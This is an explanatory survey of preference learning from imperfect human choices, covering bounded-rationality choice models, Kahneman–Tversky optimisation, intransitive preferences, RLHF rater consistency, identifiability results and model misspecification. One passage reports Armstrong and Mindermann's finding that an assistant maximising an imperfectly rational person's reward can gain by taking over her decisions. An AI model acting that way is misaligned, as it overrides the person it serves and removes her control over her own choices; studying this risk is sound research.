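An observer sees the menu and the choice but not the chooser's impressions or comparisons, so the observer has to average over everything the chooser might have noticed. That calculation is too slow for preference learning. De Peuter and colleagues therefore trained one neural network to estimate the expected worth of each option from simulated impressions, and a second to predict the choice from the menu and the chooser's utility function and level of noise. On sets of three gambles, the first network ranked the options in the same order as the original method in 92% of cases.

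They compared this cognitive model with Bradley–Terry and with the linear context logit. The linear context logit is an earlier model in which each attribute's weight shifts with the average attributes of the menu. For example, price might count for more when every hotel on the list is expensive. They also tested a combination of the two context models. Each score below is the sum of −ln(probability) over the choices people made in held-out data, using the probability the model assigned to each choice, so lower is better.

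| Choices | Bradley–Terry | Linear context logit | Cognitive model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| The more compact of two voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| One of six hypothetical cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| The best value of three rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The combined model improved on Bradley–Terry by 4% to 7% on every set except the cars, where the linear context logit scored best. The researchers designed the hotel menus to produce context effects and the property menus to cover the whole range of these effects, so the gains may be smaller on everyday menus.

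Better predictions don't guarantee better estimates of what people value. The district data allow a partial check, because small groups of people had separately ranked six larger sets of districts. De Peuter and colleagues measured how well each model's inferred utilities matched these rankings, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The model that best predicted the district choices was not the one that best matched the rankings. Bradley–Terry scored 0.16, the linear context logit 0.29, the cognitive model 0.62 and the combined model 0.53.

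This is a large improvement, and it is in the utilities rather than the predictions. However, the question was which district looks more compact, and the answer is closer to a judgement of fact than a preference. Six rankings alone can't produce the reported significance (p < 0.001), so the 25 repeated fits were presumably counted as further evidence. The context models also needed extra constraints on their parameters to give good utilities. For the cognitive model, these included a prior that the researchers chose from their knowledge of how the model works. In simulated design tasks, such as planning a drainage network, the cognitive model also learned from fewer questions.

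### Gains and losses

The wording of a choice can matter because it tells people what to compare an outcome with. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory represents this with a reference point z₀. People value an outcome z by how far it lies above or below z₀:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for gains

v(z) = −λ·(z₀ − z)^α for losses

In 1992 they estimated median values of α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25 from choices about money. A gain of €10 is then worth 7.6 and a loss of €10 is worth −17.1. The full theory also includes a rule for how people weight probabilities, for example by giving rare events too much weight. Without this rule, a person with these median values would bet €10 on a coin toss only if she stood to win at least €25.

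Suppose two shops charge the same final prices, but one describes the difference as a €10 discount for cash and the other as a €10 surcharge for cards. The reference point is the card price in the first shop and the cash price in the second. A learner that ignores reference points would infer that €10 matters more than twice as much to a customer in the second shop. To correct for this, the learner has to know which price the customer regarded as normal.

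Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, used this idea to train language models. Their method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, needs only a mark for each response saying whether it is desirable. It starts from the implied reward

r = ln[π(response) / π₀(response)]

where π₀ is the probability that the language model gave the response before this training and π is the probability it gives now. Training then maximises the average value of the marked responses:

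v = λ_D · σ(c·(r − z₀)) if desirable

v = λ_U · σ(c·(z₀ − r)) if undesirable

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), c sets how quickly the value levels off, and λ_D and λ_U weight the desirable and undesirable marks. The reference point z₀ is the average implied reward of the language model's own responses. If λ_D = c = 1 and z₀ = 0, doubling the original probability of a desirable response raises its value from 0.50 to 0.67, but going from ten to twenty times the original probability raises it only from 0.91 to 0.95. Training therefore does little to change the probability of responses that are already far from the reference point.

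For language models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, the method matched or beat direct preference optimisation, a popular way of training on comparisons without a separate reward model. It could do so with up to 90% fewer examples of desirable outputs. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on the method to make reasoning models more factual.

These results concern training and don't establish that raters are loss-averse about text. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the curve measured in 1992 with the function σ because the original was numerically unstable. Developers choose λ_D and λ_U to suit the training data, without measuring anyone's aversion to bad responses. The reference point comes from the language model's probabilities, not from anything a rater had in mind. The original experiments also concerned money that people could win or lose, whereas a rater has nothing at stake when reading a chatbot's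 answer.

Ethayarajh and colleagues explicitly don't claim that a simple loss function fully accounts for human behaviour. They also found that a simpler method with rewards of +1 and −1 did as well as direct preference optimisation on all but the largest model they tested. Much of the benefit may therefore come from how the loss function affects training, whether or not it describes people accurately.

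### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Prospect theory still gives every option a number once the reference point is fixed, so its rankings are transitive. Tversky looked for people whose rankings aren't. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), he offered students pairs of these gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
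| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The students saw the prizes as numbers but the chances of winning as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring chances looked nearly alike. Between neighbouring gambles, most students in the main experiment tended to choose the larger prize, taking A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E. But the difference in chances between A and E was easy to see, and there they tended to choose E. No set of scores can put each gamble above the next and also put E above A.

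*Intransitivity of Preferences* shows that such cycles can be systematic, but not how common they are, because Tversky chose his eight participants from 18 students for showing signs of the pattern in a first session. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued that people in similar experiments mostly behave as though they have a transitive ranking on every trial, but the ranking varies between trials.

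A person's preferences can form a cycle if her ranking varies. Suppose she is equally likely to rank three options A then B then C, B then C then A, or C then A then B. Two thirds of the time she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, taking each pair separately. The same cycle appears when three people who each hold one of these rankings vote. Any single ranking satisfies at most two of the three preferences, so varying rankings can't produce a cycle in which each preference holds more than two thirds of the time. Uneven attention can also produce votes that no set of scores fits.

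*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives two reasons why a single utility function may not fit a person's choices. She may be unable to tell apart options of similar value, or she may have several conflicting utilities. The first reason resembles how the students treated similar probabilities. A learner could keep a reward function and explicitly model either her difficulty telling options apart or her separate utilities.

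General preference models take a different approach and drop the single score. They learn the probability that one option beats another directly, as

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A, B)), with s(A, B) = −s(B, A)

In a simple version, each option gets a position (x, y) on a plane instead of a score, and s(A, B) = x_A·y_B − y_A·x_B. Three options spaced evenly around the unit circle form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time. The best Bradley–Terry fit to the same votes gives all three the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair.

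The learner can then represent what people chose even when no ranking could, but one drawback is that there may be no best option. In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which instead looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the three-way cycle, that policy gives each response a third of the time.

The learner also gives up the reward. A win probability doesn't measure how much better one option is in units that can be added over the steps of a task or traded off against other goods. The model can also need more data, because without further structure, 100 responses have 4,950 separate win probabilities but only 99 independent gaps between scores. Nor does the model separate wants from errors, so it would record the failure of Tversky's students to notice small differences in chance as part of what they want. It also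 can't represent the decoy effect, because the probability that Paris beats London is the same whatever else is on the list. *From Weights to Words* (2026) notes that the single score remains the standard in RLHF.

### Answers made up on the spot

All of these models assume that a stable reward or set of win probabilities lies behind the answers. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question at different times often gave almost unrelated answers, which suggested that many of them had no opinion to report. Later, the psychologist Paul Slovic described how people construct preferences while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, a person may choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one she turned down.

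In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the same is true of many answers in RLHF data. They sort answers into four kinds. A non-attitude carries no information about values because the rater had no preference. A constructed preference carries some information but depends on what was salient to the rater. A measurement artefact comes from confusion about the task. A genuine preference is fairly stable.

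One proposal is to check whether raters give the same answer when they see the same item again, when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, when the order changes, and when different items concern the same value. The first two checks have been applied to existing data from PRISM and PluriHarms. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful various requests are, both on 100-point scales.

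In PRISM, one person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical answer differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In PluriHarms, one person rated a request about defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Ratings of two requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

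These results show that unstable answers exist, but don't measure how common they are in RLHF. The classification relies on the researchers' judgement of whether an item gives people anything to have a preference about. The wording test used seven pairs of requests, and one researcher judged only three of them equivalent. In PRISM, 20% of similar pairs have inconsistent ratings in the main analysis, compared with 55% in an appendix that counts many more pairs.

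### What filtering removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of raters also gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so removing inconsistent raters makes the verdicts stricter.

This result comes from simulated panels of five raters drawn from everyone, from the more consistent half or from the less consistent half. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 requests when the panels had only the more consistent raters, and for 11 when they had only the less consistent ones. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so 17 is about 11%. The headline figure seems to add the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is about 18.7%.

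The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. It divides how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, by how much the same number of her ratings, chosen at random, would vary. But the requests within a theme differ. Suppose two raters each see a mild and a severe request about privacy, and a mild and a severe one about self-harm.

| | Privacy, mild | Privacy, severe | Self-harm, mild | Self-harm, severe |
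|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 20 | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Rater 2 | 20 | 90 | 20 | 90 |

Rater 1 judges only by topic and counts as perfectly consistent. Rater 2 judges by severity and has a ratio above 1, so the filter would remove her, even though her ratings may be perfectly stable and arguably more thoughtful than Rater 1's.

This strengthens the objection that filtering may remove real disagreement. If lenient raters score as inconsistent more often, filtering for consistency also favours the stricter raters in a dispute about how strict to be. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) explains that whether this matters depends on the raters' role. If raters are standing in for the developers, or giving evidence about a fact, disagreement between them can be a sign of error. If they represent a population's views, or have some authority over how the system should behave, there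 is no reason to expect them to agree, and dropping the lenient raters then makes the sample less representative.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that filtering may discard valid answers along with noise, and that nobody has yet shown that it improves reward models. They suggest giving unstable answers less weight as a milder alternative. They also accept that an answer that varies with context can reveal a weak preference, so a learner can reasonably infer, as the noisy-choice model does, that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts leans towards A. But they object to treating every varying answer this way, since some vary because the person had no preference and others because of wording that a learner should ignore.

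Asking the same person the same question twice avoids the problem of the two raters above, because only the person's answer can change. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 rating task. However, repeating items doesn't reveal whether different raters interpret a question the same way. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass the consistency check, and the learner will still be combining answers to two different questions.

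## Can preferences be told apart from the bounds on them?

The diner who ordered dish A seven times out of ten seems to like A more. If her β is 1, a gap of 0.85 in A's favour predicts these orders. A gap of 0.85 in B's favour predicts them just as well if her β is −1, which would mean that she tends to order the dish she likes less. The predictions match because the minus signs on the gap and on β cancel. A mistake about the sign of β therefore reverses her inferred preferences, though a mistake about its size is often harmless. Hardly anyone would take the second explanation seriously, but her orders can't rule it out, and a thousand more wouldn't help because both explanations would fit them equally well.

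### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem goes far beyond the sign of β. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour. The planner is their name for the choice model, and it contains all her biases and limits. A planner and a reward together explain her policy π if

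p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward, some planner produces π when given that reward. This is true because we can choose a planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. If a woman leaves a burning building by the nearest exit, her behavior is consistent with wanting to get out and planning well, but also with wanting to stay inside and planning very badly.

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner has a complete description of what she would do in every situation.

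An assistant that doesn't know her reward can't play safe either. Suppose dish A is worth 1 to the diner and dish B −1, or the other way round, and an assistant orders for her. If it always orders A, she loses either nothing or 2. If it flips a coin, she loses 1 on average in both cases. No rule guarantees a loss below 1, which is half of the worst possible loss. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2017:

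max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over R and π′ of Regret(π′, R)

Here π is the assistant's policy, and its regret is the reward it gives up compared with the best policy for R. A policy's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the difference in reward under R between the best policy and the worst, so at least one of them must be half that difference or more. This bound is for the worst case over all possible rewards. A learner with reason to think that most people like A could expect to do better, but that reason would have to come from something other than the diner's orders.

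### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They describe three very simple explanations that fit any behaviour. The table applies them to the man who sets his alarm for six and turns it off when it rings.

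| What he wants | How he chooses | What an assistant should do for him |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: every action is worth 0 | He acts as he does whatever his reward | Anything at all |
| Exactly what he does: each thing he does is worth 1 and everything else 0 | He takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Let him carry on |
| Anything else: each thing he does is worth −1 and everything else 0 | He takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Make him do something different, all the time |

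All three are absurd, but no other explanation can be much shorter. Running an explanation's planner on its reward reproduces the man's behaviour, so adding a short instruction to do this turns any explanation into a program for his behaviour. An explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest such program, and each one in the table is that program plus a few extra lines.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is longer. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation also has to specify what counts as a bias, and views on this differ between cultures, between neighbours and over a person's life. The behaviour doesn't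 contain this information, so including it makes the explanation longer. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra binary digit halves an explanation's probability, so 20 extra digits make it about a million times less likely.

The result doesn't depend entirely on this conjecture. Even if the sensible explanation were as short as the three in the table, simplicity would give no reason to choose it over them. Simplicity also can't separate the sensible explanation from its mirror image, in which the man has the opposite reward and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, because the mirror image adds little more than two minus signs.

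### Does the argument hold up?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A language could use a single 0 for the sensible explanation and make every other explanation enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to languages in which a few basic operations, such as negating a reward or finding the largest number, take little space. Ordinary programming languages should meet this condition. To favour the sensible explanation, a language's designer would have to build in a view of what people want, which is what the learner was supposed to find out.

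Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the absurd explanations among the simplest. Limiting the complexity of only the reward, or only the planner, doesn't exclude them, because each has one trivial half. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but others would take their place, such as one in which the man is indifferent in some situations and does exactly what he wants in the rest.

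The assumption that the learner sees only behaviour is easier to challenge. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards can beat her hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. However, someone who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

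Inspection could also avoid the result about simplicity. The shortest program for the man's behaviour may well work by consulting something like a list of goals and planning towards them. The explanation in which he wants nothing would then still contain that list, but as part of the planner instead of the reward. A learner that could read the program might find the list, if it had a rule for recognising which part of a program is a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this is hard even for Alice, because a variable called "Bob's behaviour" may not represent Bob's behaviour. It would be harder for a human brain, because its parts don't have labels.

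Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope a learner given a few of these could infer the rest from data.

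These assumptions matter a great deal when the learner can influence the person. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, her purchase could mean that she now wants it or that the advertisement overrode what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that an assistant built to maximise an imperfectly rational person's reward can gain by taking over her decisions, even if only to make her pursue her own goals better.

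### What stays ambiguous when the learner knows the choice model

Researchers also use "identifiability" for a milder problem. Suppose a woman takes the train to the coast more often than the bus to the hills, and is known to follow the noisy-choice model with β = 1. The learner can calculate how much more she values the first trip as a whole, but not how much of the difference is due to the train and how much to the coast.

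New circumstances can settle this. If a bus to the coast starts running and she then uses the bus and the train equally often to get there, it must be the coast she likes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe exactly which rewards remain possible under the standard choice models, and note earlier work showing that combining several environments narrows them down. The learner may not even need to find the exact reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that inferred rewards carry over to new environments if the environments already observed differ enough in where actions lead. (Formally, their transition matrices must be linearly independent.)

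A new bus route doesn't help a learner that has no model of how she chooses, because her even split could also result from preferring the hills and repeatedly picking the worse trip.

Getting a single answer also doesn't show that it is right. A learner can remove the milder ambiguity by convention, for instance by setting the reward of one action to zero in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that if the person doesn't follow the assumed choice model, the resulting reward is still well defined but may not be the person's own.

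### Where the missing assumption could come from

One way to tell preferences apart from bounds is to observe tasks whose reward the learner already knows, such as the beginner's trip to the buoy. The learner can then attribute any unexpected behavior to the planner and apply what it learns about the planner to other tasks.

This assumes that she plans the same way when the reward is unknown. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, rely on this assumption but call it strong, because people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Someone who plans well in a maze may plan badly for her retirement. Her planning may also improve with practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that many methods for learning from imperfect people assume that their behaviour doesn't change over time. Somebody also has to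 know the reward in the first tasks without inferring it from behaviour.

Another approach is to assume that people are roughly rational, which rules out the diner with β = −1 and the man who does the opposite of what he wants. But it doesn't rule out that the man is perfectly rational and wants exactly what he does, which would mean that he wanted to set the alarm, then wanted to turn it off, and at eight wanted to regret it. The more rational the learner assumes he is, the better this explanation looks. The learner therefore also needs limits on what a person can want. Shah and colleagues, for example, let the reward depend on where a person is but not on which action she takes.

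Resource rationality offers a more detailed standard because it predicts which mistakes a sensible mind with limited resources would make. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that it could in theory supply a prior over planners, but they object that the calculation seems extremely difficult, and that it would treat people's goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

The learner could also ask people which of their choices were mistakes. If the man says at eight that he should have gone running, the learner seems to have good reason to attribute the lie-in to a bound. What people say about their choices can be informative. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) used language models to find the reasons people gave, in their own words, for choices between risky options. These reasons implied the choice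 people actually made 95% of the time, and they explained people's decisions more simply than reasons inferred from choices alone. However, someone who made up a reason to fit her choice would also produce a match.

The main objection is that people's judgements of their own mistakes are unstable too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments from 1974 in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a problem about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. In another study, the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values. A person's principles can also conflict with her judgements of particular cases. A dinner guest may agree that her ranking of two slices of cake shouldn't depend on whether there is a third. But to avoid looking greedy, she takes the medium slice when there is a large one, and the small slice when the large one has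 gone. She wouldn't call either choice a mistake, so a learner that used her principle to correct her would infer the wrong preferences.

### Deciding which choices count

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method that ranks options from a person's choices without requiring a hidden reward. They describe each choice by the options available and the circumstances, such as the time of day or the wording of the question. Option x ranks above option y if, in all the situations that count, the person never chooses y when x is available. If her choices between the two conflict, the method leaves them unranked.

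For the man with the alarm, running and sleeping are unranked, because he chooses running at night and sleeping in the morning. If he never chooses to get up at six and do housework when he could run or sleep instead, running and sleeping both rank above housework. An assistant could act on that ranking without deciding whether his nighttime or morning choice is right.

To rank more options, the analyst has to leave out some choices. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices where there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. One of their examples is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Nobody concludes from this that the visitors enjoy looking left or want to be run over.

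The strongest objection is that the inferred preferences depend mostly on which choices the analyst excludes. If the analyst excludes nothing, the coffee shopper who pays full price every morning is taken to prefer the more expensive coffee, because she never buys the cheaper one available round the corner. In the alarm example, running ranks higher if the analyst excludes the morning choices and sleeping ranks higher if the analyst excludes the night choices, and the man's choices can't show which to exclude. The strict rule also handles random mistakes badly. Because the diner ordered each dish at least once, the rule leaves the dishes unranked, and it would do so even if she had ordered B only once in a thousand dinners.

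### Learning how people choose

A learner with one of these assumptions can try to infer the choice model instead of having a researcher write it down. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated people who moved around small grids. One kind chose optimally, and five other kinds each had a different bias. Two of the five discounted hyperbolically, one naive and one sophisticated, and a third saw only a few steps ahead. The overconfident kind overestimated the probability of a move's most likely result, and the underconfident kind underestimated it. Each kind also had a version that followed the noisy-choice rule.

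The learner used a neural network built to imitate step-by-step planning. It first trained the network to produce the observed behaviour from rewards, then searched for rewards that would make the network behave like the person. The score is the reward earned by acting on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum possible, averaged over all 12 kinds of people.

| What the learner assumed | Score |
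|---|---|
| It knew the rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| People were close to optimal at first, and it then adjusted planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
| People followed the noisy-choice model | 79.7% |
| People were optimal | 67.0% |
| Nothing: it learned planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

Learning the choice model scored seven to ten points higher than assuming noisy choice. Most of the advantage came from people who chose without noise, whom the noisy-choice model describes badly. But the learner with known rewards gained most with noisy people who discounted hyperbolically. It scored over 98% with them, while the learner that assumed noisy choice scored 75% to 77%.

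Using a neural network as the planner lowered the score for an optimal chooser, from 98% with an exact planning calculation to 87% for the learner that knew some rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. Their results support this for people who choose without noise, since the exact calculation did better for them even when they were biased. But the exact calculation treated people as nearly optimal, and for ordinary noisy choosers it scored only 9%, against 91% for the learner with known rewards.

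The last row of the table is what Armstrong and Mindermann would lead us to expect. The learner that started from nothing predicted behaviour best. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the grids, it predicted 72% of an optimal chooser's actions, compared with 62% for the learner with known rewards. The planner and reward it found fitted together well, but the reward was almost worthless as a guide to what the person wanted.

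In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without an imitation planner. The training examples pair behaviour with known rewards. They prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, the network's answers approach the best anyone could infer from the behaviour. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the method came close to the maximum score for every kind of person.

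They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm. In one test, the arm in the demonstrations only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking anything up. A policy trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, against 90% for one trained on the true reward. In other tests, the demonstrations showed the arm reaching for the wrong place, in the extreme case a mirror image of the goal. The learner could still work out the goal as long as different goals led to different movements, because the training examples showed how the two were related. Known rewards are likewise enough to show that the diner has β = −1.

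The theorem holds only if the new behaviour comes from the same source as the training examples. A network trained on people who reach for the mirror image of their goal would infer the wrong goal for anyone who reaches straight for it. The method also needs a lot of labelled data. For the pick-and-place task, Schwarzer and colleagues normally used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled situations each. With 80 tasks and 100 situations each, the score fell to almost zero. These labels are easy to produce in a simulator, but for human preferences someone would have to supply them.

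Another approach changes the bound while keeping the reward the same. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that first watches ordinary demonstrations, then draws the person's attention to features those demonstrations left unclear and asks for new ones. The learner assumes the same reward for both sets of demonstrations but a different rationality parameter for each. Suppose someone carries a mug over a laptop, then keeps the mug well clear of it once the robot mentions the laptop. The learner infers that she cared about the laptop all along and hadn't been thinking about it. She may instead have taken the question as a hint about what the robot's makers wanted, but the learner can't detect this because it assumes a constant reward. The researchers also set the two rationality levels using simulated feedback, so they may not match those of real people.

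### People who keep making the same mistake

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, kept the idea that people are roughly rational but applied it to habits instead of single choices. In their model, the probability that a person has a given policy is

P(π) ∝ exp(β·J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward she can expect from following it. She is likely to have a good policy, but if she has a bad one she will keep following it.

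In the paper's example, a person walks to work and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is better. Suppose the learner knows that B is better by 1 and that β = 1. The ordinary noisy-choice model gives a 27% chance that she takes A on any day, and observing the four days doesn't change this. Now suppose she has one of two habits, taking A on nine days in ten or taking B on nine days in ten. If J is her average reward per day, the learner initially assigns a 31% probability to the habit of taking A. After four days it is almost certain that she has this habit, so it predicts A on the fifth day with a probability of 90%.

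Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. A neural network represented the range of possible policies, and the model updated its predictions during a single game of less than three minutes. It predicted players' actions nearly as well as a model trained on many other people's games. The ordinary noisy-choice model did no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens.

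The researchers knew the reward in all these tests and left inferring it to future work. They expect the model to help because a choice model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't recover the right reward when it isn't. But a better choice model can also show that behaviour is weaker evidence of the reward than it seemed. Suppose a learner starts with even odds that either route is better for the walker by 1. After she takes route A for four days, a learner using ordinary noisy choice assigns a 98% probability to her preferring A. A learner that allows for the two habits assigns 69%, and that figure will never rise much however long she keeps taking A, because the later days only confirm the habit. It would learn more from decisions that her habit doesn't cover, such as which way she goes when A is closed.

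The model still depends on the normative assumption that good policies are more likely than bad ones. If β were negative, a preference for the other route would explain the same walks.

### Predicting choices without explaining them

The largest models of human choice are built to predict choices. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected choices13k, a data set of people's choices between gambles in roughly 13,000 problems. *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies* explains that they expressed families of theories as neural networks with different constraints, then compared how well each fitted the data. Older theories such as prospect theory left much of the variation unexplained, even when machine learning tuned their formulas. According to *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*, the resulting theory says that people mix strategies depending on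 features of the gamble, such as its largest and smallest prizes.

A preference learner can use such a model to see what its own choice model misses. But the data reflect how people behaved in that experiment, including any carelessness. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, examined problems in which one gamble is better whatever one's attitude to risk, such as even odds of €10 or €20 against even odds of €10 or €15. In choices13k, people's answers to such problems leaned towards an even split. Thomas and colleagues attribute this to extra noise in people's decisions, and a model with added noise supported this explanation.

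They could recognise the noise because they assumed that people prefer more money to less. A network trained only to predict does not need that assumption. It reproduces the near-even split, which could equally come from people who hardly care about the extra €5.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced Centaur. Its developers took a language model with 70 billion parameters and trained it further on written descriptions of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that Centaur predicted behaviour better than every specialised model it was compared with.

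Orr and colleagues dispute that Centaur's success at predicting behaviour makes it a model of how people think. A theory of memory rules some things out, for instance that people remember long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur could learn to predict such false data as easily as real data, so its success is little evidence of how people's minds work. They also note that bounded rationality is meaningful only if a model specifies the bounds, and Centaur specifies none. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise questions whether a model that matches people's behaviour must share their mental mechanisms.

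The limit is even firmer for preference learning, because perfect prediction would not be enough to identify preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already assumes a learner that predicts everything a person will do, so it would still apply to a perfect version of Centaur. That model could predict that the shopper will pay full price for coffee tomorrow without representing whether she likes that coffee or hasn't heard of the other shop.

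Accurate prediction can still save a preference learner work. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* splits the task into two stages. The first estimates how likely each action is in each situation, which any good predictor can do, and the second converts these probabilities into rewards. A model like Centaur might serve as the first stage and estimate what people would choose from menus they have not seen. The second stage assumes that people follow the noisy-choice model with a positive β, and better predictions in the first stage do not test that assumption.

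## How far do errors in the choice model distort the inferred preferences?

Misspecification is a mismatch between the choice model a learner assumes and how a person actually chooses. The mismatch can be large, as when a learner treats a short-sighted person as a far-sighted one who makes random mistakes, or small, as when it assumes her discount factor is 0.91 instead of 0.90. Some mismatch is almost certain. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study that found observable differences between people's behaviour and behaviour generated from the standard models. The mismatch matters less if a nearly correct choice model leads to nearly correct preferences, but researchers disagree about whether it does.

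### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared many biases by writing each one as a change to the Bellman update, a standard way to compute optimal behaviour:

V_new(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a)·[R(s, a, s′) + γ·V_old(s′)]

V(s) is an estimate of the total reward a person can expect from state s onwards. For each action, the update adds the immediate reward to the old estimate for the next state, then keeps the largest sum. Repeating the update until the estimates stop changing gives the true values, and the optimal action in each state is the one with the largest sum. A bias can enter at any part of the equation.

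| Part | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Worse actions also get some weight | Noisy choice |
| Probabilities | Raised to a power n and rescaled | Illusion of control, if n is above 1 |
| Probabilities | Good (or bad) outcomes get extra weight | Optimism (or pessimism) |
| Reward | Large amounts count for less, and losses get their own weight | Distorted gains and losses |
| Sum of present and future | The larger of the two matters most | Attention to the most intense moment |
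| Discounting | Lower γ, only a few updates, or hyperbolic discounting | Short-sightedness |

With n = 2, for example, a person treats an 80% chance of success as 94%.

Chan and colleagues simulated choosers with each bias in 20 randomly generated decision problems. Each problem had ten states and two actions, and each action led to one of two states by chance. Three states each carried a reward with four possible values, which made 64 candidate reward functions. The learner watched up to 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule exactly to all 64, so any error came from the behaviour or the choice model. The score was the log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the true reward), so lower is better. A learner that gave all 64 equal probability would score ln 64, about 4.2.

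### Worse than not looking

When the learner assumed noisy choice but the person had a different bias, its log loss could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. This happens when the learner assigns a high probability to something false. For example, when the walker stopped for cake because she planned only two steps ahead, the noisy-choice learner lowered the probability that the dinner was worth 10 to her from 50% to about 0.1%. If the dinner was worth 10, the learner's log loss rose from 0.7 to 6.9.

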